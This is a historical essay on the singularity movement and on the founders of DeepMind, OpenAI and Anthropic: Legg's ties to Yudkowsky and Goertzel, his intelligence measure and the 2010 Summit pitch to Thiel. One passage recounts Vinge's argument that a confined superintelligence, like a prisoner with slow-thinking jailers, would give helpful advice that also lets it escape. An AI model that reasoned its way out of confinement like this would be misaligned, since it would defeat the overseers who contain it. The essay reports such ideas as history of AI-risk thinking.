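# The singularity movement and the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: personal ties and corporate mission language

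## The singularity movement and the founders of three AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired it, and the other founders included Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman. In 2021, a group left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The group included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

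Some of the founders first encountered the idea of machines more intelligent than humans, or found early funding, in a small movement that expected such machines and called their arrival the singularity. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the movement's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which organised the conference under an earlier name, lists both talks in *Singularity Summit*. Yet the companies came to describe their work in different terms. DeepMind said its purpose was to "solve intelligence", OpenAI wrote of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) that "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic wrote of "frontier" AI.

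The founders may have avoided the movement's vocabulary because it sounded eccentric, or they may never have shared the movement's beliefs. They may also have been writing for investors, recruits and officials to whom the older words meant little. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company or founder.

### Where the singularity came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam did not date the conversation,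 make clear which of them chose the word, or mention intelligent machines in the passage.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected the resulting explosion to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's quotation leaves out this condition.

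Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected Good's machine with Ulam's word. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt to do so in print. Ten years later, he presented the essay that most later writers cite, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a single computer, a large network and its users, a very close link between person and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

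Vinge thought the aftermath was unforeseeable because of the speed of change. Natural selection tests things slowly, out in the world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such trials much faster again would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals, and it could make still better minds at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge therefore described the singularity as a point where existing models of the world must be discarded. He thought that von Neumann, in the conversation recounted in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

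Vinge also thought the event would be very hard to stop or contain. He argued that automation gives such a large advantage in trade and war that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought confining the machine would fail too. He asked the reader to imagine a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who over a few years would surely come up with helpful advice that also let him escape. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it weaker than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Human extinction was among the outcomes he considered. Still, people would start the process, so they had some freedom to set its initial conditions. Those who later organised around the singularity took much the same position, that it was coming and someone should steer it.

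In the essay, Vinge wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, he expected hardware improvements to level off early in the 2000s. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, in which case the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

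Most general readers learned of the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Unlike Good, Kurzweil based his argument mainly on the long-term exponential growth of computing and other technologies. He put the singularity at about 2045 and predicted that people themselves would change, as reflected in the book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*. The word "singularity" thus referred to an acceleration of history, a self-improving machine, a horizon past which nobody can predict, and a predicted date. For AI companies, the useful sense is the one closest to Vinge's: the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that the future cannot be foreseen.

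### Transhumanists and Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Bostrom reproduces a more formal definition from its adherents, which covers both a movement that considers such improvement possible and desirable, and the study of the promises and dangers of the technologies involved. An earlier definition, which Max More dates to 1990 in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, refers to continuing the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form.

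Transhumanism is a claim about what people ought to do and the singularity is a forecast about machines, so a person can accept one without the other. Bostrom noted in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed, with some thinking the singularity likely and others thinking AI would probably never bring any very sudden change.

People interested in the two ideas did share a meeting place. More, who had moved from Britain to California, and a friend writing as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 ("extropy" was a made-up opposite of entropy). According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, they printed fifty copies. The magazine's readers formed the core of an e-mail list in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and the Extropy Institute was founded between the two. They discussed life extension, machine intelligence, space travel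 and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the Extropians made, since many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist views there. Its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, who both later spoke at the Singularity Summit.

The Extropians were libertarian at first, and their press coverage was mixed. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the London *Observer*, described them as a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult whose members hoped for immortality and wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. That reputation led to changes within the movement. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to develop a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness"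 that critics saw in the earlier gatherings. More himself replaced "spontaneous order", the most libertarian of his principles, with "open society".

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the neighbouring field of nanotechnology famous as the building of almost anything, atom by atom. By 2005, Bostrom reported, worldwide research funding for nanotechnology ran to billions of dollars, but little of the work fitted Drexler's vision, and mainstream researchers had tried to distance themselves from his claims. This precedent of scientists keeping a visionary project's name while distancing themselves from the visionary was well known in these circles, and it makes it easy to imagine an AI company doing the same deliberately. Showing whether any of the three did so requires evidence from the founders themselves.

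### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of the Extropian list. Brian Atkins was posting there from a posthuman.com address by the end of 1997 (Atkins 1997). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was also a regular. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, when he was twenty, and Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for it.

The institute at first aimed to make the singularity come sooner. Its early output included a document called "The Plan to Singularity" and a project for a new programming language, Flare, meant to help create a superhuman AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky also changed the meaning of "Singularitarian", which an Extropian had coined in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. His "Singularitarian Principles" applied the word to activists, and it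 has since usually meant someone who expects the singularity and works to bring it about safely. Kurzweil used it more loosely, for anyone who had understood the idea and thought about what it meant for their own life.

Safety became part of the institute's programme only after the founding. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about a benevolent superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Within eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence with it. If it doesn't, rushing is a mistake, because people could build a very capable machine with goals indifferent to human welfare before anyone knows how to give it better ones. He turned to what he called friendly AI, the problem of designing a system whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system changes. The institute kept the singularity in its name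 but from then on mainly warned about it. This matters for understanding the founders of the AI companies, because someone who took ideas from Yudkowsky in 2000 could have come away with nearly the opposite advice from someone who did so in 2010.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began to support the institute around 2005, bringing far more money than it had received before. The institute also started work in Silicon Valley that year. The *Timeline* places both the move and Thiel's first support under Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009. In the same years Yudkowsky was writing long series of essays on reasoning and AI, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009, around which the "rationalist" community formed. People who did not attend conferences could now read the institute's arguments every day.

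In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just acquired the Summit, and that the two organisations had agreed to avoid confusion between their names. Researchers had also told the institute that a "partisan"-sounding name could make them feel awkward about working there. Its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

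### The Summit, 2006 to 2012

The institute, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006. It stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between there and New York. According to MIRI, each meeting had about 25 speakers over two days, and attendance regularly exceeded 800. Thiel helped pay for the summit and also spoke in several years, including a 2007 talk on financial markets and the singularity. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, spoke in 2011 and 2012.

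The Summit programmes are a poor guide to who was a singularitarian, because they included critics and people who spoke on other subjects. At the first Summit the environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke under the title "Being good enough", and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, a critic of Kurzweil's dates, said he was trying to muse rationally about the scenario. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period and not an event. In 2008 the organisers put Kurzweil on stage with John Horgan, a science journalist who wrote that year that the singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. By 2012 the speakers included the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence and Temple Grandin on how different people think.

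### Grades of tie, and the words to look for

Founders could have four sorts of connection with this movement, and each is evidence for something different.

Taking part in the movement means speaking at the Summit, working with the Singularity Institute or joining discussions on its lists and sites. Programmes, recordings and archives can show whether a founder did so. Raising money from the movement's backers, chiefly Thiel, shows that a founder persuaded someone who took the singularity seriously to invest, but investors and founders also have other motives. Reading the movement's writings can deeply shape a founder's views without any meeting, but the evidence is usually the founder's own account, often given years later. Knowing people in the movement is the weakest evidence of a founder's beliefs, since friends may think differently and the Bay Area's AI researchers, rationalists and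 investors were few enough that many of them shared friends.

The 2012 Summit programme lists Olah in a session for Thiel Fellows, young people who received grants from Thiel's foundation to work on their own projects instead of attending university. Olah therefore had two separate ties to the movement, having taken part in a Summit and received money from one of its backers. The grant went to Olah personally, nine years before Anthropic existed, and is not evidence of who financed the company.

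For the companies, the comparison uses mission texts, meaning the launch announcements, charters, legal filings, "about" pages and prospectuses in which a company states its purpose. The search terms are "AGI" (or "artificial general intelligence"), "superintelligence", "benefit", "safe", "frontier", "singularity", and "transhuman" or "posthuman", including related forms such as "beneficial" and "safety". Only a complete text can show that a word is missing, so a text known only from quotations is evidence only for the words quoted.

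The same test gives an awkward result for the movement's own organisation, the Singularity Institute. The mission it kept when it changed its name contains "benefits" but no other word from the list. It does not mention the singularity, although the institute's staff clearly had it in mind. The institute was using "benefit" before OpenAI existed, so a company that adopted the word was not necessarily abandoning the movement's language. People inside the movement also had reasons to stop using "singularity" that did not involve a change of belief. The word may have fallen out of use partly because it had become too vague. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a LessWrong thread on the renaming, one commenter welcomed the change because the old word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

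## Shane Legg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the naming of artificial general intelligence, 2000 to 2010

Shane Legg had closer ties to the singularity movement than any other founder of the three companies. In the ten years before DeepMind was founded, he worked for Ben Goertzel (an adviser to the Singularity Institute by 2010), recommended the institute in his doctoral thesis, and spoke to a transhumanist group in London about how superhuman AI might go wrong. He also proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", which AI companies later adopted and defined in their own ways.

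### Webmind and Yudkowsky's talk

According to *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), an announcement of one of Legg's talks, he trained in mathematics in New Zealand and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, before returning to academia in 2003. One of his employers was Intelligenesis, later called Webmind, a start-up that Goertzel had founded.

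Yudkowsky gave a talk at the company in 2000, and Legg has since said that was when he began to take superintelligence seriously. At the time, Yudkowsky was either still trying to hasten the singularity or just starting to worry about it, so a listener could have come away more excited than afraid.

By the time of the talk, Legg may already have expected human-level AI. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the last ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI for 2025. If "ten years" is exact, he first made the prediction slightly before the talk. Yudkowsky may then have had more influence on what Legg thought would follow human-level AI than on when he expected it to arrive.

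Working for Goertzel also did not mean sharing the Singularity Institute's views. Goertzel advised both the institute and Singularity University, but in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) he explained at length why he disagreed with the institute about how to do AI research. He wrote it after people influenced by the institute had attacked a post about his own AI project.

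### From "Real AI" to AGI

In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew this title was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other researchers' AI was not real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. The book came out under that title, and Goertzel began using the term more widely.

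Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to the term. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to their builders, especially since the chess computer Deep Blue was a strong player. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a different claim, which they associated with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the *g* factor of psychology, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still objected to every word of "artificial general intelligence". He thought "artificial" suggested a mere tool, no real system could be completely general, and nobody had a very clear idea of what intelligence was.

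Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the same phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Gubrud is the first person known to have used the term, which Legg proposed again about five years after the article. Goertzel had not heard of the article, so it probably did not influence his choice of the term.

The new label gave the movement's technical goal a name that computer scientists could use. AGI is a kind of machine, while the singularity, in Vinge's sense, is a prediction about history, so someone can try to build AGI whether they expect the singularity, doubt it, or have no opinion. The term omits the "beyond" in the editors' description of their book, implies no date, and leaves open whether the machine would improve itself and whether it would be safe.

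By Goertzel's account, he rejected the names "Real AI" and "strong AI" because they could offend or confuse other researchers. His account does not support reading the choice of "AGI" as the start of a retreat from the movement's language, and singularitarians could use the term as comfortably as anyone else.

### A formula for intelligence

Researchers had a name for artificial general intelligence but no settled account of what general intelligence is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) complained that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and that the problem is worst for machines very different from people. They collected experts' informal definitions and turned their common features into a mathematical measure of intelligence. The measure became the centre of Legg's doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano in Switzerland, which Marcus Hutter supervised.

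In the thesis Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, started from the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts and perceives. The environment is whatever it interacts with, which might be a game, a puzzle or a nuclear power plant. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent has to work out for itself what earns reward, so the goal is contained in the environment. Legg then defined the intelligence of an agent π as

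$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. The limit of 1 keeps the totals finite and removes the need to decide how much less a distant reward should count than an immediate one.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that assumes simple explanations are more likely will therefore do better on the measure, on average.

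For example, suppose there were only three environments: predicting an endless run of zeros, alternating between two actions, and playing chess. If the shortest programs for them were 3, 5 and 10 bits long, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. Real programs would be much longer, but they would rank in the same order.

| Agent | Reward for zeros | Reward for alternation | Reward for chess | Weighted total |
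|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Predictor of zeros | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| General learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.138 |

The general learner ranks first overall, although one specialist is better at predicting zeros and the other is better at chess. A program that can only predict zeros scores more than a hundred times as high as a perfect chess player. Legg made the same comparison with Deep Blue and admitted that the result went against intuition. He argued that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any person who can play chess can also predict a row of zeros. He added that AI had moved backwards by this standard, because researchers had turned from simple general systems to ever more specialised ones.

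The measure also favours planning. In one of Legg's examples, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. In step *k* it can rest, for a reward of 2 to the power −(*k*+4), or climb, for no reward. From the top it always slides down in the next step, and sliding in step *k* earns 2 to the power −*k*. Over the first two steps, an agent that considers only the next reward will rest and earn 1/32 plus 1/64, or about 0.05, while one that climbs and then slides will earn 0.25.

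A version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected long-run reward. It would need infinite computing power. The measure is also impossible to compute in full, because no program can calculate K exactly, and any practical test can only sample the environments. Its weights also change somewhat with the programming language chosen for the descriptions. Legg argued that a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible and that better tests could follow. He presented one at the 2010 Singularity Summit, in what *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blogger's report on the event, called the most interesting talk there.

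Like the name AGI, Legg's formula describes how capable a machine is but not whether its goals are good for people. An agent scores well by collecting whatever reward its environments offer. Legg discussed what such a machine might do to humanity separately, in the last chapter.

### What the thesis said about danger

Legg called the title *Machine Super Intelligence* "deliberately provocative". He wrote that the subject was almost taboo among researchers, who assured the public that the cleverest computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant. He argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, but did not try to prove that they would come.

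Part of the argument was about hardware. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, whereas a machine could fill a building. The fibres that connect neurons carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and wires on a chip carry them about 4 million times faster. Citing Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Legg repeated a crude estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 performed 10^15. He reckoned that if the estimate was a hundred times too low, the necessary computer would take about ten years longer to arrive. He saw several possible routes to the software, including finding a practical version of AIXI, simulating the brain, and evolving programs with his own measure as the test of fitness. He thought it very difficult to say how likely any of them was to work.

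Legg was more definite about what would happen after a success. He expected that once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, people would soon build a larger and more powerful one, and that this would lead to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. He quoted Good's 1965 passage at length but, like Bostrom, left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He did discuss the problem of control himself, writing that the outcome could be great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Since ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, he argued, people who waited until intelligent machines seemed close would start thinking about the problem too late.

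Legg directed his readers to the Singularity Institute for work on AI safety, calling it "perhaps the premier organisation dedicated to the safe and beneficial development" of powerful AI. He cited speakers from its 2007 conference, including Thiel and Kurzweil, as a sign that serious people were beginning to pay attention. He described Yudkowsky as its principal research fellow and mentioned his writings on "Friendly AI", adding that none had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The institute in turn included a work by Hutter among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was investigating whether AIXI theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines.

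This chapter is unusually good evidence of a founder's beliefs, because Legg wrote it two years before DeepMind existed, for examiners who had no obvious reason to welcome it. It shows that he knew the institute's work, wanted others to read it and took its central worry seriously. He used the term AGI only in passing in the thesis. In the preface he mentioned a community interested in "so called artificial general intelligence", without saying that he had proposed the name.

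Legg shared the institute's worry but not its plan. In 2009 he described the plan, as he understood it from outside, as a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying on one heavily constrained project was almost certain to fail. He proposed something closer to a venture capital company, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make progress, all the effort would go into making its design as safe as possible. In a comment on LessWrong, he said he wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of safe AI before anyone built AGI, but Legg expected that somebody would build it anyway, so his approach gave people who feared AGI a reason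 to help develop it.

### The Halloween talk

By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. On 31 October that year he spoke to the group UKH+ at Birkbeck College. The event directory Lecture List (2009) named the UK Transhumanist Association as the organiser. A user named estropico (2009) advertised the talk, in *ExtroBritannia*, on the Extropian mailing list from which the Singularity Institute had grown. Legg's abstract began with AI's forgotten ambition to build an intelligent machine and ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent one was a good idea.

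David Wood, who chaired the meeting, wrote two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) that about 50 people attended and that most of the two hours was spent on theory. Legg reported that a cut-down version of AIXI could already learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and Pac-Man without being programmed with the best way to play them. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

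On the slide, Legg assumed that desktop computers capable of a petaflop (10^15 calculations per second) would be widely available, that AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks (a kind of many-layered neural network), and that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He concluded that many groups would be working on AGI designs that resembled the brain, and that some would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be about a thousand times more powerful than a desktop. Programs that were nearly at human level on an ordinary machine would then run on these supercomputers, and superintelligence might appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. The problem, he wrote, was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

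Wood considered two responses, and neither satisfied him. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, because groups in many countries worked independently. Hoping that AGI would take longer seemed reckless to him.

In a blog post that December, Legg put the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025. His average estimate was 2028, because he also gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. A desktop computer with two of the best graphics cards could then do about 10^13 calculations per second, so the petaflop desktop still needed a hundredfold improvement. But he no longer expected computing power to be the obstacle. Neuroscientists had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and the cortex was the hard part. He guessed that within ten years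 machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks would be good enough to take its place in an AGI.

Speaking to UKH+ counts as taking part in the movement, but it does not make Legg a transhumanist. He spoke about what machines might do, and neither his abstract nor Wood's account shows him recommending that people use technology to extend their lives or improve their minds.

### Lugano and Oxford, March 2010

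Four months later Legg was in Lugano for AGI-10 (2010), a conference named after the term he had suggested to Goertzel. He chaired a session on universal search, a branch of the theory behind AIXI, and gave a workshop talk called "How should we get serious about developing AGI?" The label brought together many kinds of people. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning from reward, gave the keynote address, and a researcher from Google taught a tutorial. The conference offered prizes named after Kurzweil. On the last afternoon Anders Sandberg, once a regular on the Extropian list, surveyed models of the singularity, and another speaker discussed safe goal systems for AGI. Someone interested only in algorithms could attend most of the sessions without having to take a view on the singularity.

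On 10 March, two days after the conference ended, Legg gave a seminar at Oxford titled *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* The abstract (Oxford Martin School, 2010) promised "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence" and did not mention superintelligence or danger.

Legg also used the movement's words with academics, although the Oxford abstract alone might suggest that he kept them for the movement's own audiences. He had put "super intelligence" in the title of his thesis, and in his December blog post he mentioned a talk "on the singularity" that he had recently given at the Gatsby Unit, a university neuroscience department.

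## The 2010 Singularity Summit and the pitch to Peter Thiel

Five months after the Oxford seminar, Legg travelled to San Francisco with Demis Hassabis, whom he had met at University College London. They were looking for money to start a company, and both were speaking at the Singularity Summit on 14 and 15 August 2010.

Hassabis was 34 and had no known history in the movement comparable to Legg's. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, Hodson describes Hassabis's career as following a long plan. At 13 Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He designed computer games, ran his own games studio until 2005, and then began a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could attempt AGI.

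### The programme

The organisers had booked the Hyatt Regency hotel. The Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised more than twenty speakers and a ballroom with 1,100 seats. An attendee's blog post, *THE SINGULARITY SUMMIT 2010 (day 1)* (2010), put the audience at six hundred and reported that the room was still almost full at seven in the evening, after ten hours of lectures. Six hundred people would not almost fill a room with 1,100 seats, so one of these figures is probably inaccurate.

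In the organisers' press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the Singularity Institute's president, Michael Vassar, announced a shift to neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement, so AI was not the main subject that year. Vassar called this "the other route to the Singularity", meaning that people might become more intelligent themselves instead of building more intelligent machines. The release listed eleven speakers, not including Hassabis or Legg.

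Hodson thought the titles of the talks, such as "Replacing Our Bodies" and "Modifying the Boundary between Life and Death", suggested an audience that "tended towards the messianic". The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes similar talks by Gregory Stock, on the evolution of post-human intelligence, and Ben Goertzel, on using AI against ageing. According to *Singularity Summit in San Francisco, 14-15August* (2010), the same hotel was to host a smaller conference in the two days after the Summit on "substrate-independent minds", which could run on something other than a brain.

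But Hodson chose the most striking titles. The press release also listed Irene Pepperberg, who studied parrot intelligence; a biologist who worked on how mutant mice regrow tissue; and James Randi, a magician famous for exposing false paranormal claims. When a reader of the release asked whether Randi was a singularitarian, another doubted that either he or Pepperberg was, and added that many people who went to the Summit did not think the singularity was close.

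### The brain's algorithms

Hassabis spoke on the Saturday. Hodson gives the title of his talk as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", while the list of talks includes one beginning "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning". Hodson writes that Hassabis started to say he would discuss different approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI".

Hassabis argued that researchers had so far tried to reach AGI in two ways. Some worked on symbolic AI, trying to write down all the rules a thinking system would need. This approach had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had not produced the desired results, and he believed the brain's mental architecture was too subtle to describe in such rules. Others tried to reproduce the brain's physical networks in a computer. He compared the scale of that task to mapping every star in the universe, but his more basic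 objection was that these researchers were studying the brain at the wrong level, like someone trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.

Hassabis proposed an approach in between, in which researchers would find out what methods the brain uses to process information and then write programs that use those methods, whatever hardware they run on. He thought this had recently become feasible because functional magnetic resonance imaging let scientists watch the brain at work. For example, he told the audience that recent studies showed the sleeping brain replays experiences and draws general principles from them. He wanted AI systems to learn in a similar way.

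Two days before the talk, he had explained the idea in *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview for Ray Kurzweil's website, The Kurzweil Library. One problem he wanted to solve, he said, was that there was no good machine-learning algorithm for getting from perceptual information to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. People do this all the time, so the brain must have a method for it, and his group at University College London was looking for that method using techniques from brain imaging to single-cell recordings. A program might then carry out the method quite differently from the brain, which works under constraints that don't apply to silicon.

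In the same interview Hassabis said that copying the whole brain would not produce AGI for at least fifty years. By contrast, the press release described another speaker at the Summit, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, as believing that people would be able to upload themselves in ten years. Hassabis preferred work like that of Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He considered Poggio's program for recognising images, whose design was based on the visual system, the state of the art.

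This argument is for a method of research and does not depend on a singularity. A neuroscientist who expected machines to improve slowly for centuries could accept all of it.

Legg's talk presented a practical test, based on the measure of intelligence from his thesis, for telling whether a program was becoming more generally intelligent or only better at one task. A company that intended to build AGI would need such a test as well as the algorithms themselves, and Hassabis had described where those might come from.

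The opening slide of Hassabis's talk had a blue swirl in the lower right corner with the word "DeepMind" under it. Hodson writes that this was the first public reference to the company. The company did not yet legally exist. According to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, it was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, probably a ready-made shell, and took its new name on 15 November, the day Hodson gives for its official founding. The interview with Kurzweil's site had introduced Hassabis as a research fellow, and he spoke of the work as a project at his university, without mentioning a company.

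### Why Thiel

Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit and that what he really needed there was one minute with Peter Thiel. He adds that Hassabis had never said why he wanted Thiel's backing in particular, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

At the previous Summit, in New York in 2009, Thiel told the audience that his biggest fear for the future was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up against people. He argued that the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. The New Atlantis's blog described the talk as "making the economic case for the Singularity". Thiel also sat on a panel about venture capital there.

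Thiel's fear of stagnation was close to the opposite of the worry at the institute he was funding. It gave him a reason to fund the people building AI, whom anyone who shared Yudkowsky's worry had a reason to slow down. Thiel supported the institute and then DeepMind, and the 2009 talk makes his support for DeepMind easier to understand than his support for the institute.

Hassabis also had few alternatives. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that he had no product in mind that might someday earn investors a return. A prominent AI researcher told him that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense". The British investor David Gammon would invest only if Hassabis and Suleyman first pitched at his home to his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was fourteen. The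 family voted unanimously in favour. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had not enjoyed the experience ("I mean, I'm a serious scientist") but could not have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon.

Thiel was rich, already took AGI seriously and had said publicly that he wanted it sooner. Hassabis could pitch to him without first arguing that AGI was possible.

### The bishop and the knight

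*Book Review*, a Substack review of Mallaby's book, says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This is compatible with Hodson's story of a year spent seeking an invitation. Hassabis wanted to get in, and Legg, who had recommended the Singularity Institute in his thesis, was much better placed to know whom to ask.

The best-known part of the story took place at a party at Thiel's house. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) recounts it, citing the *New York Times*. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to bring it up. He remarked that the best players understood the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Chess books usually count each as worth three pawns, but a bishop can cross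 the whole board in one move and always stays on one colour, while a knight moves only a short distance and can eventually reach any square. Strong players spend much of their judgement on which of the two a position favours.

"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told the *Times*, and he called chess his "unique hook". Thiel agreed to see him the next day. Business Insider says all three founders were at that meeting, but *Book Review* mentions only Hassabis and Legg going to America, so Suleyman may not have been there.

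Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". But the founders wanted to stay in London, and Thiel had never invested outside the United States. Hassabis recalled that Thiel regarded the power of Silicon Valley as almost mythical and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. The founders eventually convinced him that there were good reasons to stay.

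### What the money bought

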